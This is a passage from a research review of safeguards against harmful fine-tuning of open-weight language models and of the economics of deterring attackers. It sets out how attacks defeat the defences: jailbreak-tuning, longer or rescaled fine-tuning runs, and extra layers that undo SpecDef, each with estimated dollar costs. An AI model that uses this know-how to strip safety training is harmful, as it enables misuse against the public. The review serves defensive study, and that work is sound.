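Vaccine disturbs the model's internal activity during safety training so that refusals survive small shifts. VAA disturbs the weights and focuses more on the safety examples the model handles worst. RepNoise pushes the model's internal activity on harmful text towards random noise, which leaves less information for fine-tuning to use. Booster simulates a single harmful training step and penalises the model for how much that step helps the attacker. Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote as a robust-basin defence but also discuss it as look-ahead, so the boundaries between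 these categories are loose.

A developer who simulates an attack during training can penalise the model for recovering knowledge, as TAR does, or for still working afterwards, as CTRAP does. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *CTRAP* that removing selected knowledge fails because a language model's general ability to adapt lets it relearn the material quickly. They therefore target that general ability, training the model so that after one simulated harmful step it answers ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token. A real attack should then push the model towards the same collapse.

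The two coupling defences need no simulated attack. SEAM arranges the weights so that the direction that improves harmful answers is roughly opposite to the one that improves harmless answers. *SDD* (2025) teaches the model to answer harmful requests with fluent, high-quality text about something else. An attacker has to undo this habit, and undoing it is meant to damage the model's ability to follow any instructions. An obvious countermeasure is to mix harmless examples into the attack data to retrain that ability.

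### Seventy-two longer attacks

Zloczower and colleagues then tested six of these defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) by letting the attack continue. They applied each defence to four open chat models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B) and attacked every defended model at three learning rates, for 72 runs. They also ran the same attacks on the undefended originals.

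Each attack trained a LoRA add-on with 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a public dataset. Training made three passes through the data in batches of eight, for a total of 3,375 steps. At 21 points during training, Zloczower and colleagues measured harmfulness on 1,000 new prompts using StrongREJECT, an automatic judge that rates from 0 to 1 how useful an answer is to someone making a harmful request. They measured capability as average accuracy on 600 questions from four general tests.

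Harmfulness was higher at the end of training than at release in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average. In most runs it rose during the first pass through the data, as it did in the undefended model. In a few runs, all at the highest learning rate, the defences failed in very different ways.

| Run | Harmfulness at release | Harmfulness at end | Capability at release | Capability at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
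| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.013 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | not given | 0.241 (peak 0.363) | 0.455 | 0.255 |

The attack on Vaccine left the model more capable than before. The attack on CTRAP, which was designed to make the model collapse, reduced the model's capability by only 0.073. Qwen3 with VAA did collapse, to about the score expected from guessing on four-option questions, although VAA was designed as an anchoring defence.

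On Llama-3.1, the defences made almost no difference. After the strongest attack, the six defended models had harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. This comparison is stronger evidence against the defences than the count of 72 out of 72, because that count includes increases as small as 0.022.

VAA on Zephyr was the exception, because its harmfulness never rose above 0.069 at any learning rate. But the defended model's capability score was 0.425 before any attack, compared with 0.664 for the original, and it fell to 0.378 under the strongest attack. The defense alone would lower the developer's model's score by more than a third, and many honest users would probably choose another model.

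This attack was mild compared with what a real attacker might do. It used one dataset, did not try to exploit the particular defence, and included no harmless data to preserve capability. It was also cheap. For example, 27,000 examples of up to 512 tokens each contain at most 13.8 million tokens. Training an 8-billion-weight model on them, with an H100 running at a tenth of its peak speed, would take less than two chip-hours by the six-operations rule and cost under $4.

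The test also has gaps. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with a single random seed and tested none of the information-removal defences. They had to adapt SAM-unlearning from a different task, so its results may not reflect the original method. They also limited the attacks to three passes, and VAA on Zephyr might fail under a longer attack.

### Retests by other people

The details of an attack can matter as much as its length, as Qi, Wei and colleagues showed in late 2024 when they retested TAR and RepNoise. According to Zloczower and colleagues, changing the random seed, the training program, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt format or the fine-tuning data was enough to overturn conclusions from the original evaluations.

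Tamirisa and colleagues traced part of the problem to their own software. A standard data-loading component had ignored their choice of random seed, so the test attacks presented examples in the same orders as the simulated attacks used in training. They also found that a supposedly harmless dataset contained a good deal of hazardous material, which had left the model open to certain prompts. After they corrected both faults, TAR held consistently for 500 steps, but at 1,000 the outcome depended on the order of the data. The figures in the table above come from the corrected version.

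The broadest retest so far is TamperBench, by Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026). They ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models and tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, so a defence got full credit if it made the model collapse under attack. Five of the models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B, including TAR, with weights their developers had published.

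At least one attack on each of the 21 models reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74. The most effective attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes the model on harmful examples that also contain a trick for getting past refusals. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review in which Casper and colleagues found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best defences withstand several hundred.

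TamperBench measures the damage a determined attacker can do, but it gives less information about what the defences cost that attacker. A model whose safeguards fail under one setting in 40 is harder to corrupt than one whose safeguards fail under all of them. Hossain and colleagues therefore also report an average over the malicious attacks, as a rough sign of how much searching an attacker would need to do. At $4 per run, though, trying all 40 settings would cost only $160.

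### A larger data budget

Researchers measure some newer defences by the resources an attacker needs to break them. *SGT* (Shin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first searches for a "safety trigger", an input that steers the model towards safe answers, then trains the weights so that the model's internal activity resembles what the trigger would have produced. Later fine-tuning should then tend to keep the model within a safe region. *SGT* reports that attackers need significantly more data to break through.

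Showing that an attacker needs more data is more useful than showing a low score after one fixed attack, because the amount of data needed directly affects the cost of removing the safeguard. How much an increase matters depends on how much data the attacker needed originally. Dombrowski and colleagues undid ordinary refusals with 51 examples, so even a hundredfold increase would require only 5,100, fewer than the 9,000 that Zloczower and colleagues used from a free public dataset. SGT would therefore add little to the cost of removing general refusals unless it raised the requirement beyond what attackers can download. For specialised material, such as detailed laboratory protocols, a tenfold increase could be a serious obstacle.

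An attacker with few examples can also train for longer by repeating them many times, or by using reinforcement learning, which needs no example answers. Varying only the number of examples therefore does not test whether a safeguard withstands longer training. SGT is not among the 15 defences in Zloczower and colleagues' survey or the defences in TamperBench, so for now the evidence for it comes from its designers' own tests.

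### Where the simulated game differs from the real one

The simulated attacker can only pick from the developer's list and must stop after a set number of steps, so it can never do better than a real one. Any removal cost the developer measures this way is therefore an upper limit on the true cost, because there may be a cheaper method that nobody has tried.

The outer loop probably widens this gap. It searches for weights on which the simulated attack fails, and its objective doesn't distinguish weights that resist harmful training in general from weights that defeat only this attack. On a large model, the reversed-loss penalty produced weights that defeated only the simulated attack. *Safety Anchor*, a 2026 defence paper, offers a reason why such weights are easy to find. Large models are so redundant that when a defence restricts one internal route to harmful behaviour, fine-tuning can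 find another.

Tamirisa and colleagues found that an early version of TAR failed against an attack missing from its training set, in which the attacker fine-tuned the model first on harmless text and only then on biology. After such attacks, the model scored 58.7% on the biology test. When they added a 64-step version of the attack to the training set, the score fell to 29.7%, even though the test attacks were 500 steps long. So developers can patch a weakness, and the patch extends to longer attacks of the same kind, but only if they find the weakness before release.

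### What a longer rehearsal would cost

The most direct remedy is a longer inner loop. Tamirisa and colleagues compared loops of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps against a 1,000-step attack, and each increase kept the attacker's loss high for longer. They say developers can therefore trade compute for robustness. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* applies the same reasoning in a method called Patcher. Patcher strengthens the simulated attack because existing defences, designed mostly for attackers who train small add-ons, fail when the attacker retrains all the weights.

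TAR's published settings give a rough estimate of how much a developer spends to raise an attacker's costs. The developer simulates 750 × 64 = 48,000 attack steps and gets reliable protection against about 500. That is 96 simulated steps for each attack step the model withstands, before counting the work of measuring *R* and *Q*. If a simulated step costs about as much as a real one, and protection keeps growing in proportion to the length of the inner loop, the developer spends $96 for every $1 it adds to the cost of a successful run.

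| Cost of the run the defence must withstand | Developer's simulation cost |
|---|---|
| $4 | $384 |
| $1,000 (RAND's lowest level) | $96,000 |
| $10,000 (a single professional) | $960,000 |
| $1 million (a criminal syndicate) | $96 million |

On these illustrative figures, a large developer could afford to price out hobbyists, since even the $960,000 is less than a quarter of the $4.2 million estimated earlier for gpt-oss-120b's training chips. Pricing out a syndicate would cost far more than training the model did.

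The assumption of steady growth is optimistic, however, because nobody has shown that it continues beyond 64 steps, and withstanding a $1,000 run would take an inner loop of thousands of steps. TAR also treats the attack as a fixed shift, a shortcut that probably becomes less accurate as the attack moves further from the original weights.

Lost usefulness may limit how far a developer can strengthen safeguards before its budget does. When Tamirisa and colleagues raised λ, the weight on tamper resistance, from 1 to 4, the average biology score after attacks fell from 39.9% to 35.2% (4.7 points). Accuracy on unrelated subjects fell further, from 62.5% to 54.7% (7.8 points).

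## Safeguards that make dangerous knowledge slow to relearn

A developer can also protect a model without simulating any attack. One way is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights, so that an attacker has to teach the model that knowledge rather than unlock it. Another is to change the weights so that all further training is slower. Most of these methods add only a few per cent to the cost of pre-training. The cost they impose on an attacker is harder to estimate, because it depends on how the attacker trains and on what counts as having relearned a subject.

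### Filtering out documents

O'Brien and colleagues checked more than 400 million documents for dangerous biology before training the *Deep Ignorance* models on 550 billion tokens. A program compared each document with a blocklist of about 6,000 terms that rarely occur outside the subject. Roughly 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed. The "strong" filter discarded the rest. The "weak" filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents and kept the ones it judged harmless.

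Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. By the six-operations rule, training one of these models would cost about $32,000, assuming chips run at 40% of peak speed and cost $2 an hour. The filter would therefore cost at most $320, plus the staff time to build it. The developer also gives up about a tenth of its training data. Scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed, although the strong filter slightly lowered the MMLU score.

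The 300-million-token attack described earlier, which left the filtered models below the unfiltered one on the biology test, ran for up to 10,000 steps. It was well aimed because its training papers came from the same collection as the test questions. For comparison, the researchers attacked a model protected by circuit breaking, a later stage of training that makes a model break down when its internal activity turns to a forbidden subject. The circuit-broken model returned to the unprotected level after a little tampering, and its protection failed even when they fine-tuned it on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models gained no dangerous knowledge from Wikipedia text, so filtering, unlike circuit breaking, protects against attackers who have no dangerous data.

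A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about research abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant abstract. An attacker who has the right documents may not need to fine-tune, at least for questions that a single passage can answer.

The much quicker attack by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, which took the strongly filtered model past 60% in about 126 steps, was faster partly because it trained the model on questions from the test itself. They used 1,020 of those questions, six at a time, and held back 255 for scoring, so 126 steps is less than one pass through the training questions. O'Brien and colleagues' attacker had to train on text about the subject instead. The filtered model still lasted longest in Rosati, Zeng and colleagues' comparison. Nine models whose developers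 had tried to remove the knowledge after training reached 60% in 20 to 66 steps at their fastest learning rates, although they started from a different base model.

### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard an entire news report about a war, even if only two of its sentences are about an outbreak of disease. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. A small classifier marked the medical tokens. The training program then replaced each one with a blank and did not train the model to predict it. Running the classifier takes a small fraction of the compute used for pre-training.

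Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Compute grows with the square of a model's size at the usual 20 training tokens per weight, so that unfiltered model would have roughly 22 million weights. The filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams. It did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects. With document filtering, an unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth of the computing power to predict medical text equally well.

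The advantage was far smaller when Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model. They compared filtering with RMU, a common unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on a chosen subject. At 1.8 billion weights, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model (Rathi and Radford round this to tenfold), and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many.

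The 7,000-fold slowdown measures how little the model knows about medicine at release, while the fine-tuning result measures how quickly it can learn. A filtered model with 1.8 billion weights has already learned English, chemistry and much of biology, which a 22-million-weight model has not. The attacker also trains it on pure medical text, while medicine appears only occasionally in pre-training data. Treating 7,000 as the increase in the attacker's cost would therefore overstate it several hundredfold. The figure of 13 is filtering's advantage over another safeguard. No ratio can be calculated against an unfiltered model, because it starts at the target level and needs no fine-tuning.

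The size of token filtering's advantage over document filtering is also unsettled. Rathi and Radford's results imply that token filtering takes about nine times as much fine-tuning to undo. When Glarou and Jaggi ran both filters for *DETER*, the ratio was 2.16 in a model with 1.03 billion weights and 1.5 or less in smaller models. They used a different training algorithm and a document filter that removed more text, and either difference could explain part of the gap.

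Token filtering also helps developers who want a model to refuse questions about the filtered subject. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, even though it had not been trained on medical content, and it did not refuse noticeably more harmless requests. The document-filtered model refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones.

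### Training against the removed documents

Filtering discards dangerous documents, whereas *DETER*, published by Glarou and Jaggi in November 2026, uses some of them as negative examples. They removed the most medical documents, a fifth of the training text, and pre-trained a model on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on the most medical of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting them. The ordinary steps repair most of the damage to the model's performance on other subjects.

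They then counted how many tokens of medical papers from the PubMed archive each model needed to match an unfiltered one. The table gives these counts in millions of tokens, averaged over three fine-tuning runs.

| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
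| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, undoing DETER took over 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering alone. The suppression steps increased training compute by about 2% and memory use by 33% to 50%. The model predicted general text almost as well as one trained without any filter, but its performance on biology fell somewhat more than under document filtering.

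The multiple is large partly because filtering set a low starting point. The largest model saw about 20.6 billion tokens in pre-training, and its suppression steps processed 2% of that, or about 412 million. Those steps added 2 million tokens to the attack. The developer therefore processes about 200 tokens for each token it adds to a successful attack, compared with TAR's 96 simulated steps for each step withstood. The full attack of 2.09 million tokens would still cost only a few cents.

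Parity may be too easy a target, however. When the filtered 521-million-weight model reached parity, it was no better at medical exam questions than before the attack. Its loss on the correct answers was 1.54 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 1.37 at the start. The 120,000 tokens had apparently taught it the style of PubMed papers but very little medicine. For the DETER model of the same size, this gap fell from 5.33 to 2.32, which still left it well behind the unfiltered model. Token counts to parity therefore understate what an attacker would need to make the model useful.

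Glarou and Jaggi also ran a longer attack on the largest models, using up to 16 million tokens. The DETER models remained worse at answering medical questions than the document-filtered models throughout, but by the end they were level with the token-filtered models. DETER's ninefold lead over token filtering in the table had therefore disappeared on question answering, which is closer to what an attacker wants than the table's measure. Combining the two methods is an obvious next step, which they leave to future work.

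### Putting the knowledge where it can be deleted

Every filter misses some dangerous documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces selective gradient masking, a training method designed to limit the damage. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the dangerous subject. Text that a classifier has labelled as dangerous may change only the reserved weights. For some of the text labelled safe, the developer switches off the reserved weights so that the model learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole network. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

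Unlabelled dangerous text tends to update the reserved weights too, because the model already uses them for that subject. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to delete. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After deletion, the model's Spanish was as good as that of an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled total. With ordinary filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million.

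They also used masking to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Relearning it took 92 million tokens, seven times as many as after RMU. A filter that removed only biology raised the requirement to 85 million tokens, and a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science raised it to 92 million. Masking therefore resisted relearning as well as the strict filter while keeping more of the neighbouring sciences. The masked model needed 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general ability.

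These 92 million tokens are about 900 times the 0.10 million that Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed, although their model was four times larger. The Wikipedia attacker probably gained nothing from learning a new style, because the unfiltered model had trained on the same kind of article. The 92 million also excludes the unrelated text that made up half of each training batch. We can't rank two defences by comparing raw token counts from different experiments, although ratios within one experiment are meaningful.

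### Paying for robustness with a second round of training

A developer who has already trained an unfiltered model could start again with filtered data, or apply an unlearning method that takes little compute but that an attacker can quickly undo. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes a compromise called UNDO. The developer first makes the model behave as if it didn't know the subject, then mixes random noise into the weights of a copy, which damages whatever they still hold. Finally, the developer trains the copy to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs, a step called distillation. The copy recovers the abilities that the unlearned model displays, but not the knowledge that was only hidden, because that knowledge doesn't appear in the outputs.

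More noise destroys more hidden knowledge, but it also takes more training to repair. The paper measures the result on a scale from plain unlearning to data filtering:

robustness = (*P*(UNDO) − *P*(unlearning)) ÷ (*P*(filtering) − *P*(unlearning))

where *P* is performance on the unwanted subject after an attempt to relearn it. Suppose an attack brings the unlearned model to 60%, a filtered model to 40% and the UNDO model to 45%. UNDO's robustness is then 0.75. The developer's cost is the number of training steps as a share of those needed to train the filtered model, and robustness rises as this share grows.

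This lets a developer choose how much protection to buy, but every increase is expensive. By the earlier estimate, the chips to train a model like gpt-oss-120b would cost $4.2 million. If distillation took a tenth as much computing as the original training, it would cost $420,000, while filtering at 1% would have cost $42,000. UNDO therefore makes most sense for a developer who did not filter in time.

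### Curvature and the size of a step

SpecDef, the defence built by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, changes how fast a model can learn anything, whereas the methods so far change the knowledge a model contains. It relies on curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move.

For a single weight *w* with loss ½*Lw*², where *L* is the curvature, one training step of size η turns *w* into (1 − η*L*)*w*. If η*L* is below 2, the weight moves towards zero, where the loss is lowest. If it is above 2, each step overshoots by more than the last and training diverges. With a curvature of 1, any step size below 2 works, but with a curvature of a million, it must be below 0.000002. Steps can't shrink indefinitely, because eventually the changes are too small to alter the number a computer stores. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues put the smallest usable step size at about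 0.000001 for many language models. If a developer raises the curvature far enough, any step small enough to keep training stable is too small to change the weights, so the attacker has no step size that works.

SpecDef does this by changing a few of the model's weight matrices. Each matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest stretches by a factor α and adds a layer that shrinks them back, so the model's answers stay the same. Benchmark scores moved by at most about one percentage point, even when α was a billion. Treating ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b takes less than 15 seconds, which makes SpecDef the quickest of these defences to apply.

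With SpecDef's α set to 10,000 on five layers of an 8-billion-weight Llama model, attempts to relearn biology broke the model at all five learning rates tested. Three training algorithms designed to cope with curvature also failed at high enough settings. But SpecDef blocks harmless fine-tuning just as thoroughly, so it fails the trainability condition.

Applying SpecDef too weakly can help the attacker, because larger slopes speed up training as long as the steps don't overshoot. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues added SpecDef to a model already protected by RepNoise. Before the addition, only 10% of the model's answers were harmful after 2,597 steps of harmful training at the lowest learning rate. With SpecDef added and α set to 1,000, 71% were harmful after 40 steps at the same rate. The fastest attack on RepNoise alone, at a higher rate, took 63 steps.

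An informed attacker can undo even a large α. If *M* is the largest stretch in a model with *n* layers, the attacker can reduce it to *M*^(1/*k*) by adding at most (*k* − 1) × *n* layers. Spreading a stretch of a million over two layers leaves 1,000 in each, and over three leaves 100. The model grows in proportion to *k*, but the stretch shrinks much faster, so multiplying α by a thousand forces the attacker to add only a few more layers. On the Llama model with one defended layer, one extra layer undid an α of 100,000, and three undid an α of a billion.

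Defending every layer makes this more expensive. SpecDef roughly doubled the size of a model with 360 million weights. The attacker then had to make the defended model about four times larger to undo an α of 100,000, and ten times larger for 10 million. At the higher setting, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. A $4 attack would then cost about $11, so the main obstacle is still the skill it takes. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that an even simpler attack is possible because SpecDef doesn't hide its added layers, and someone who recognises them can merge them back into the model.

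They proved that, under standard assumptions about how networks are built, only changes to the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit. The same counterattack therefore works against any defence of this kind. The proof doesn't rule out defences that work differently, such as depriving the attacker of knowledge or data.

### A rescaling that leaves the answers unchanged

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues used a related idea to cast doubt on filtering, showing that two sets of weights can give identical answers yet learn at very different speeds.

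A model whose output is the product of two weights, *q* × *k*, illustrates why. The output is 1 both when *q* = 1 and *k* = 1 and when *q* = 10 and *k* = 0.1, so no test of the output could distinguish them. But the slope of the output with respect to each weight equals the other weight. With a step size of 0.01, one training step towards a higher output raises it by about 0.02 in the first case and about 1 in the second, fifty times as much. Language models contain many such pairs in their attention layers, which control what earlier text the model draws on. Rescaling the pairs takes a single pass over their weights.

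The rescaling described earlier let the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model match the unfiltered one on its training questions, and the opposite rescaling made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. Without rescaling, the unfiltered model needed 125 updates to reach 60% on those questions, and the filtered model needed 150. After the opposite rescaling, the unfiltered model needed 225. Its final score on held-back questions fell from 60% to 43%, slightly below the filtered model's 45%. A developer could therefore have produced the filtered model's apparent resistance by rescaling alone.

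This shows that removing information from a model does not guarantee slow relearning. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues also prove this with a model that outputs *a* × *x* when the right answer is *x*. Released with *a* = 0, the model always outputs 0, which reveals nothing about the answer. One training step of size 1 sets *a* to 1, and the model then always gives the right answer. A guarantee would have to limit what training can do, as well as the information the model contains at release.

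The evidence against filtering itself is weaker. It comes from one pair of models, with three runs of 293 updates in each condition, and every run used plain gradient descent at the same learning rate. The attacker trained on test questions, as in the earlier attack, and only 100 questions were held back for scoring. Each score therefore has a sampling error of about five percentage points, almost as large as the gap between the rescaled filtered model (54%) and the unfiltered one (60%), so the test can't show whether rescaling closed that gap.

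A higher learning rate may also have produced some of the speed-up without rescaling. In a simpler experiment with a single trainable block of weights, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues found that changing the scale had exactly the same effect as changing the learning rate. They tried three learning rates in a test on BERT-tiny, where rescaling cut the time to relearn a deleted subject from 280 steps to 25. But that was a single run, and the model learned fastest at the highest rate tried both with and without rescaling, so an even higher rate might have narrowed the difference.

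In their introduction, they call the original resistance result an artefact of how the weights were written down. In their discussion, they claim only that filtering can still slow an attack but can't guarantee it. The experiments support this more modest claim. Nobody has repeated the 300-million-token attack on a rescaled model. Rescaling also adds no knowledge to the model, so the attacker still has to find the data, which was the largest item in the earlier estimate for a first attack.

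*DETER* includes no test against rescaling. Glarou and Jaggi gave the attacker the best of several learning rates for each model, so a poorly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the 20-fold advantage. But a single learning rate speeds up or slows down all the weights together, whereas rescaling changes their speeds relative to each other. Rescaling might leave the advantage intact or mostly remove it. Since the attack takes only minutes on a model of that size, anyone who has the models could test this quickly.

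### Larger models

Larger models usually learn more from each example, which helps an attacker. Rathi and Radford found that the fine-tuning needed to restore medical knowledge, as a share of pre-training compute, fell as models got larger for every method they tested. It fell fastest for RMU, so the relative advantage of filtering grew. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, larger document-filtered models needed slightly fewer fine-tuning tokens than smaller ones, even though their pre-training was nine times longer.

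The count for token filtering rose by less than half from the smallest model to the largest, while DETER's rose about fivefold. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that larger models separate medicine from other subjects earlier in training, so suppression can target medicine more precisely. Similarly, Shilov and colleagues found that less unlabelled knowledge leaked into the rest of the network as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. Even for DETER, however, the attack shrank as a share of the pre-training tokens, from 0.017% to 0.010%.

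If DETER's growth continued at the same rate up to 100 billion weights, about a hundred times the largest size tested, reaching parity would take about 68 million tokens. By the six-operations rule, the run would cost roughly $60 with chips at 40% of their peak speed, or $230 at 10%. This is only an illustration, since the trend rests on four sizes and Glarou and Jaggi used a gentler setting for the largest. But it suggests that even a defence that improves with size would do little to exhaust an attacker's computing budget. Finding 68 million tokens of good text on a dangerous speciality could be much harder.

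The following table compares the developer's costs with the attacker's. UNDO is not included because its robustness is given as a position between unlearning and filtering rather than as an attack cost.

| Safeguard | Developer's cost | Attacker's cost | Largest model | Strength of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | Under 1% more compute; about 10% of the data | Still short of the unfiltered model after 300 million tokens of papers; about 126 steps to 60% using test questions | 6.9 billion weights | Strongest: a long attack by its designers, then outside attacks with several learning rates and with rescaling |
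| Token filtering (Rathi and Radford) | A classifier costing a small fraction of pre-training | 13 times the tokens needed after RMU | 1.8 billion | Moderate: best learning rate for each model; a second team found a smaller advantage over document filtering; harmless subject |
| Suppression during training (*DETER*) | About 2% more compute; 33% to 50% more memory | 2.09 million tokens, 20 times as many as after filtering | 1.03 billion | Limited: designers' tests only; one pre-training run per model; no rescaling; harmless subject |
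| Gradient masking (Shilov and colleagues) | 5% to 6% more compute | 92 million tokens, as many as after strict filtering | 254 million | Limited: designers' tests only, measured by text prediction |
| SpecDef (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues) | Seconds of computing; loss of harmless fine-tuning | No working run for an uninformed attacker; a model 4 to 10 times larger for an informed one | 20 billion | Strong on its limits: its designers proved how to defeat it, but tested this on small models or single layers |

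## How much defence it takes to deter one attacker

The safeguards described so far raise an attacker's costs by anywhere from a few cents for computing to tens of thousands of dollars for data. How much this helps the developer depends on how the attacker responds. Someone who expects to gain $10,000 from a harmful model will hardly notice an extra $50, but might give up over an extra $9,000. The deterrence threshold is the level of defence at which staying away becomes the attacker's best response. A model from the economics of computer security shows how to calculate it, building on an older model in which the attacker doesn't respond to the defence.

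### Spending against an attacker who never reacts

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect information such as a customer list. Let *v* be the chance that an attack succeeds under the existing protection, and *L* the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that someone attempts one. Without further spending, the company expects to lose *vL*. Spending an amount *z* lowers the chance of success to *S*(*z*, *v*), which they call the security breach probability function. The net benefit of the spending is

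[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security lowers the chance of a breach, but by less than the dollar before it. The company should therefore keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar.

Where that point lies depends on the shape of *S*. The first of their two families of functions is

*S*(*z*, *v*) = *v* ÷ (α*z* + 1)^β

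where α and β measure how effective the spending is. With both set to 1, the best amount to spend is √(*vL*) − 1. If *v* is 0.75 and *L* is 10, that comes to 1.74. The chance of a breach falls from 75% to 27%, and the company's total cost (expected loss plus spending) falls from 7.5 to 4.48.

In the second family, *S*(*z*, *v*) = *v*^(α*z* + 1), every dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk. If the risk declines at rate *k*, the best amount to spend is ln(*kvL*) ÷ *k*. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(*x*) ÷ *x*, where *x* = *kvL*, and it never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%. The share is small when defence is ineffective, because little of it is worth buying, and also when defence is very effective, because a little is enough. Gordon and Loeb proved that the share never exceeds 1/e in the first family either, where the limit is 25% if β is 1.

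In the second family, protecting a very vulnerable system can cost too much to be worthwhile. With *L* at $400,000 and α at 0.00001, the company should spend nothing when *v* is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7.

Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, and the mathematician Baryshnikov independently extended the 37% rule to all log-convex functions, in which each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before. The rule can fail for other functions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed functions that meet Gordon and Loeb's original assumptions but justify spending up to 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed a technical condition on smoothness, the figure rose to nearly 100%. In that case the risk falls to zero in almost a straight line, so the last dollar removes nearly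 as much risk as the first.

A model developer can't simply adopt the 37% rule. Gordon and Loeb assume that new security spending has no fixed costs, and they exclude catastrophic losses. They also count only the company's own losses, whereas most of the harm from a misused AI model falls on other people. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) describes a later version of the model that adds losses to outsiders, which raises the amount worth spending. Most importantly, Gordon and Loeb hold the threat constant however strong the defence becomes, so their model can't account for deterrence.

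### An attacker who decides how often to try

*Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) keeps the breach probability function but adds an attacker who sees the finished defence before deciding how hard to try. The paper takes this attacker from a Cold War model of weapons deployment developed at RAND around 1951.

The attacker makes *y* attempts at a cost of *c* each. Every attempt succeeds with probability *s* = *S*(*z*, *v*), independently of the others. The first success is worth *G*, and further successes add nothing. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

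*T* = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*y*

and the attacker chooses *y* to maximise *GT* − *cy*.

To find the threshold, write *h* for −ln(1 − *s*), which is close to *s* when *s* is small. Starting from nothing, a little effort raises the chance of success at a rate of *h* per attempt, so it brings in *hG* per attempt and costs *c*. The attack stops paying when the two are equal, which happens at

*s* = 1 − e^(−*c*/*G*)

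If the gain is ten times the cost of an attempt, the attacker stays away once the success rate *s* falls to 9.5%. This is slightly below the 10% at which a single attempt breaks even, because the formula allows fractions of an attempt. Ebel and Mitra call the cost of pushing *s* down to this level the price of deterrence.

While *s* is above the threshold, the attacker's best number of attempts is ln(*hG*/*c*) ÷ *h*. This number rises and then falls as the defence improves. Against a weak defence, one or two attempts will almost certainly succeed, so the attacker has no reason to pay for more. Against a better one, the attacker needs more attempts to keep a good chance of success, and the gain still justifies them. Eventually each attempt adds so little to the chance of success that the attacker cuts back, and then gives up. At the peak, the attacker spends 37% of *G*. This matches Gordon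 and Loeb's ceiling because the attacker's problem has the same form. The attacker pays to reduce the chance of failure, and each attempt removes the same percentage of the chance that remains.

As a developer improves its safeguards, the overall chance of a breach, 1 − *c*/(*Gh*), keeps falling even while the attacker tries harder. A rise in attacks after the improvement is therefore not a sign that the improvement failed.

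### Full, partial or no defence

The developer chooses *z* to minimise *LT* + *dz*, where *d* is the price of one unit of defence and *T* now reflects the attacker's best response. Ebel and Mitra prove that the best choice is always one of three kinds: "all in" (buying enough defence to deter the attacker), "some" (stopping at a partial defence) or "none" (adding no defence). Spending beyond the deterrence threshold is wasted because the attacker has already left.

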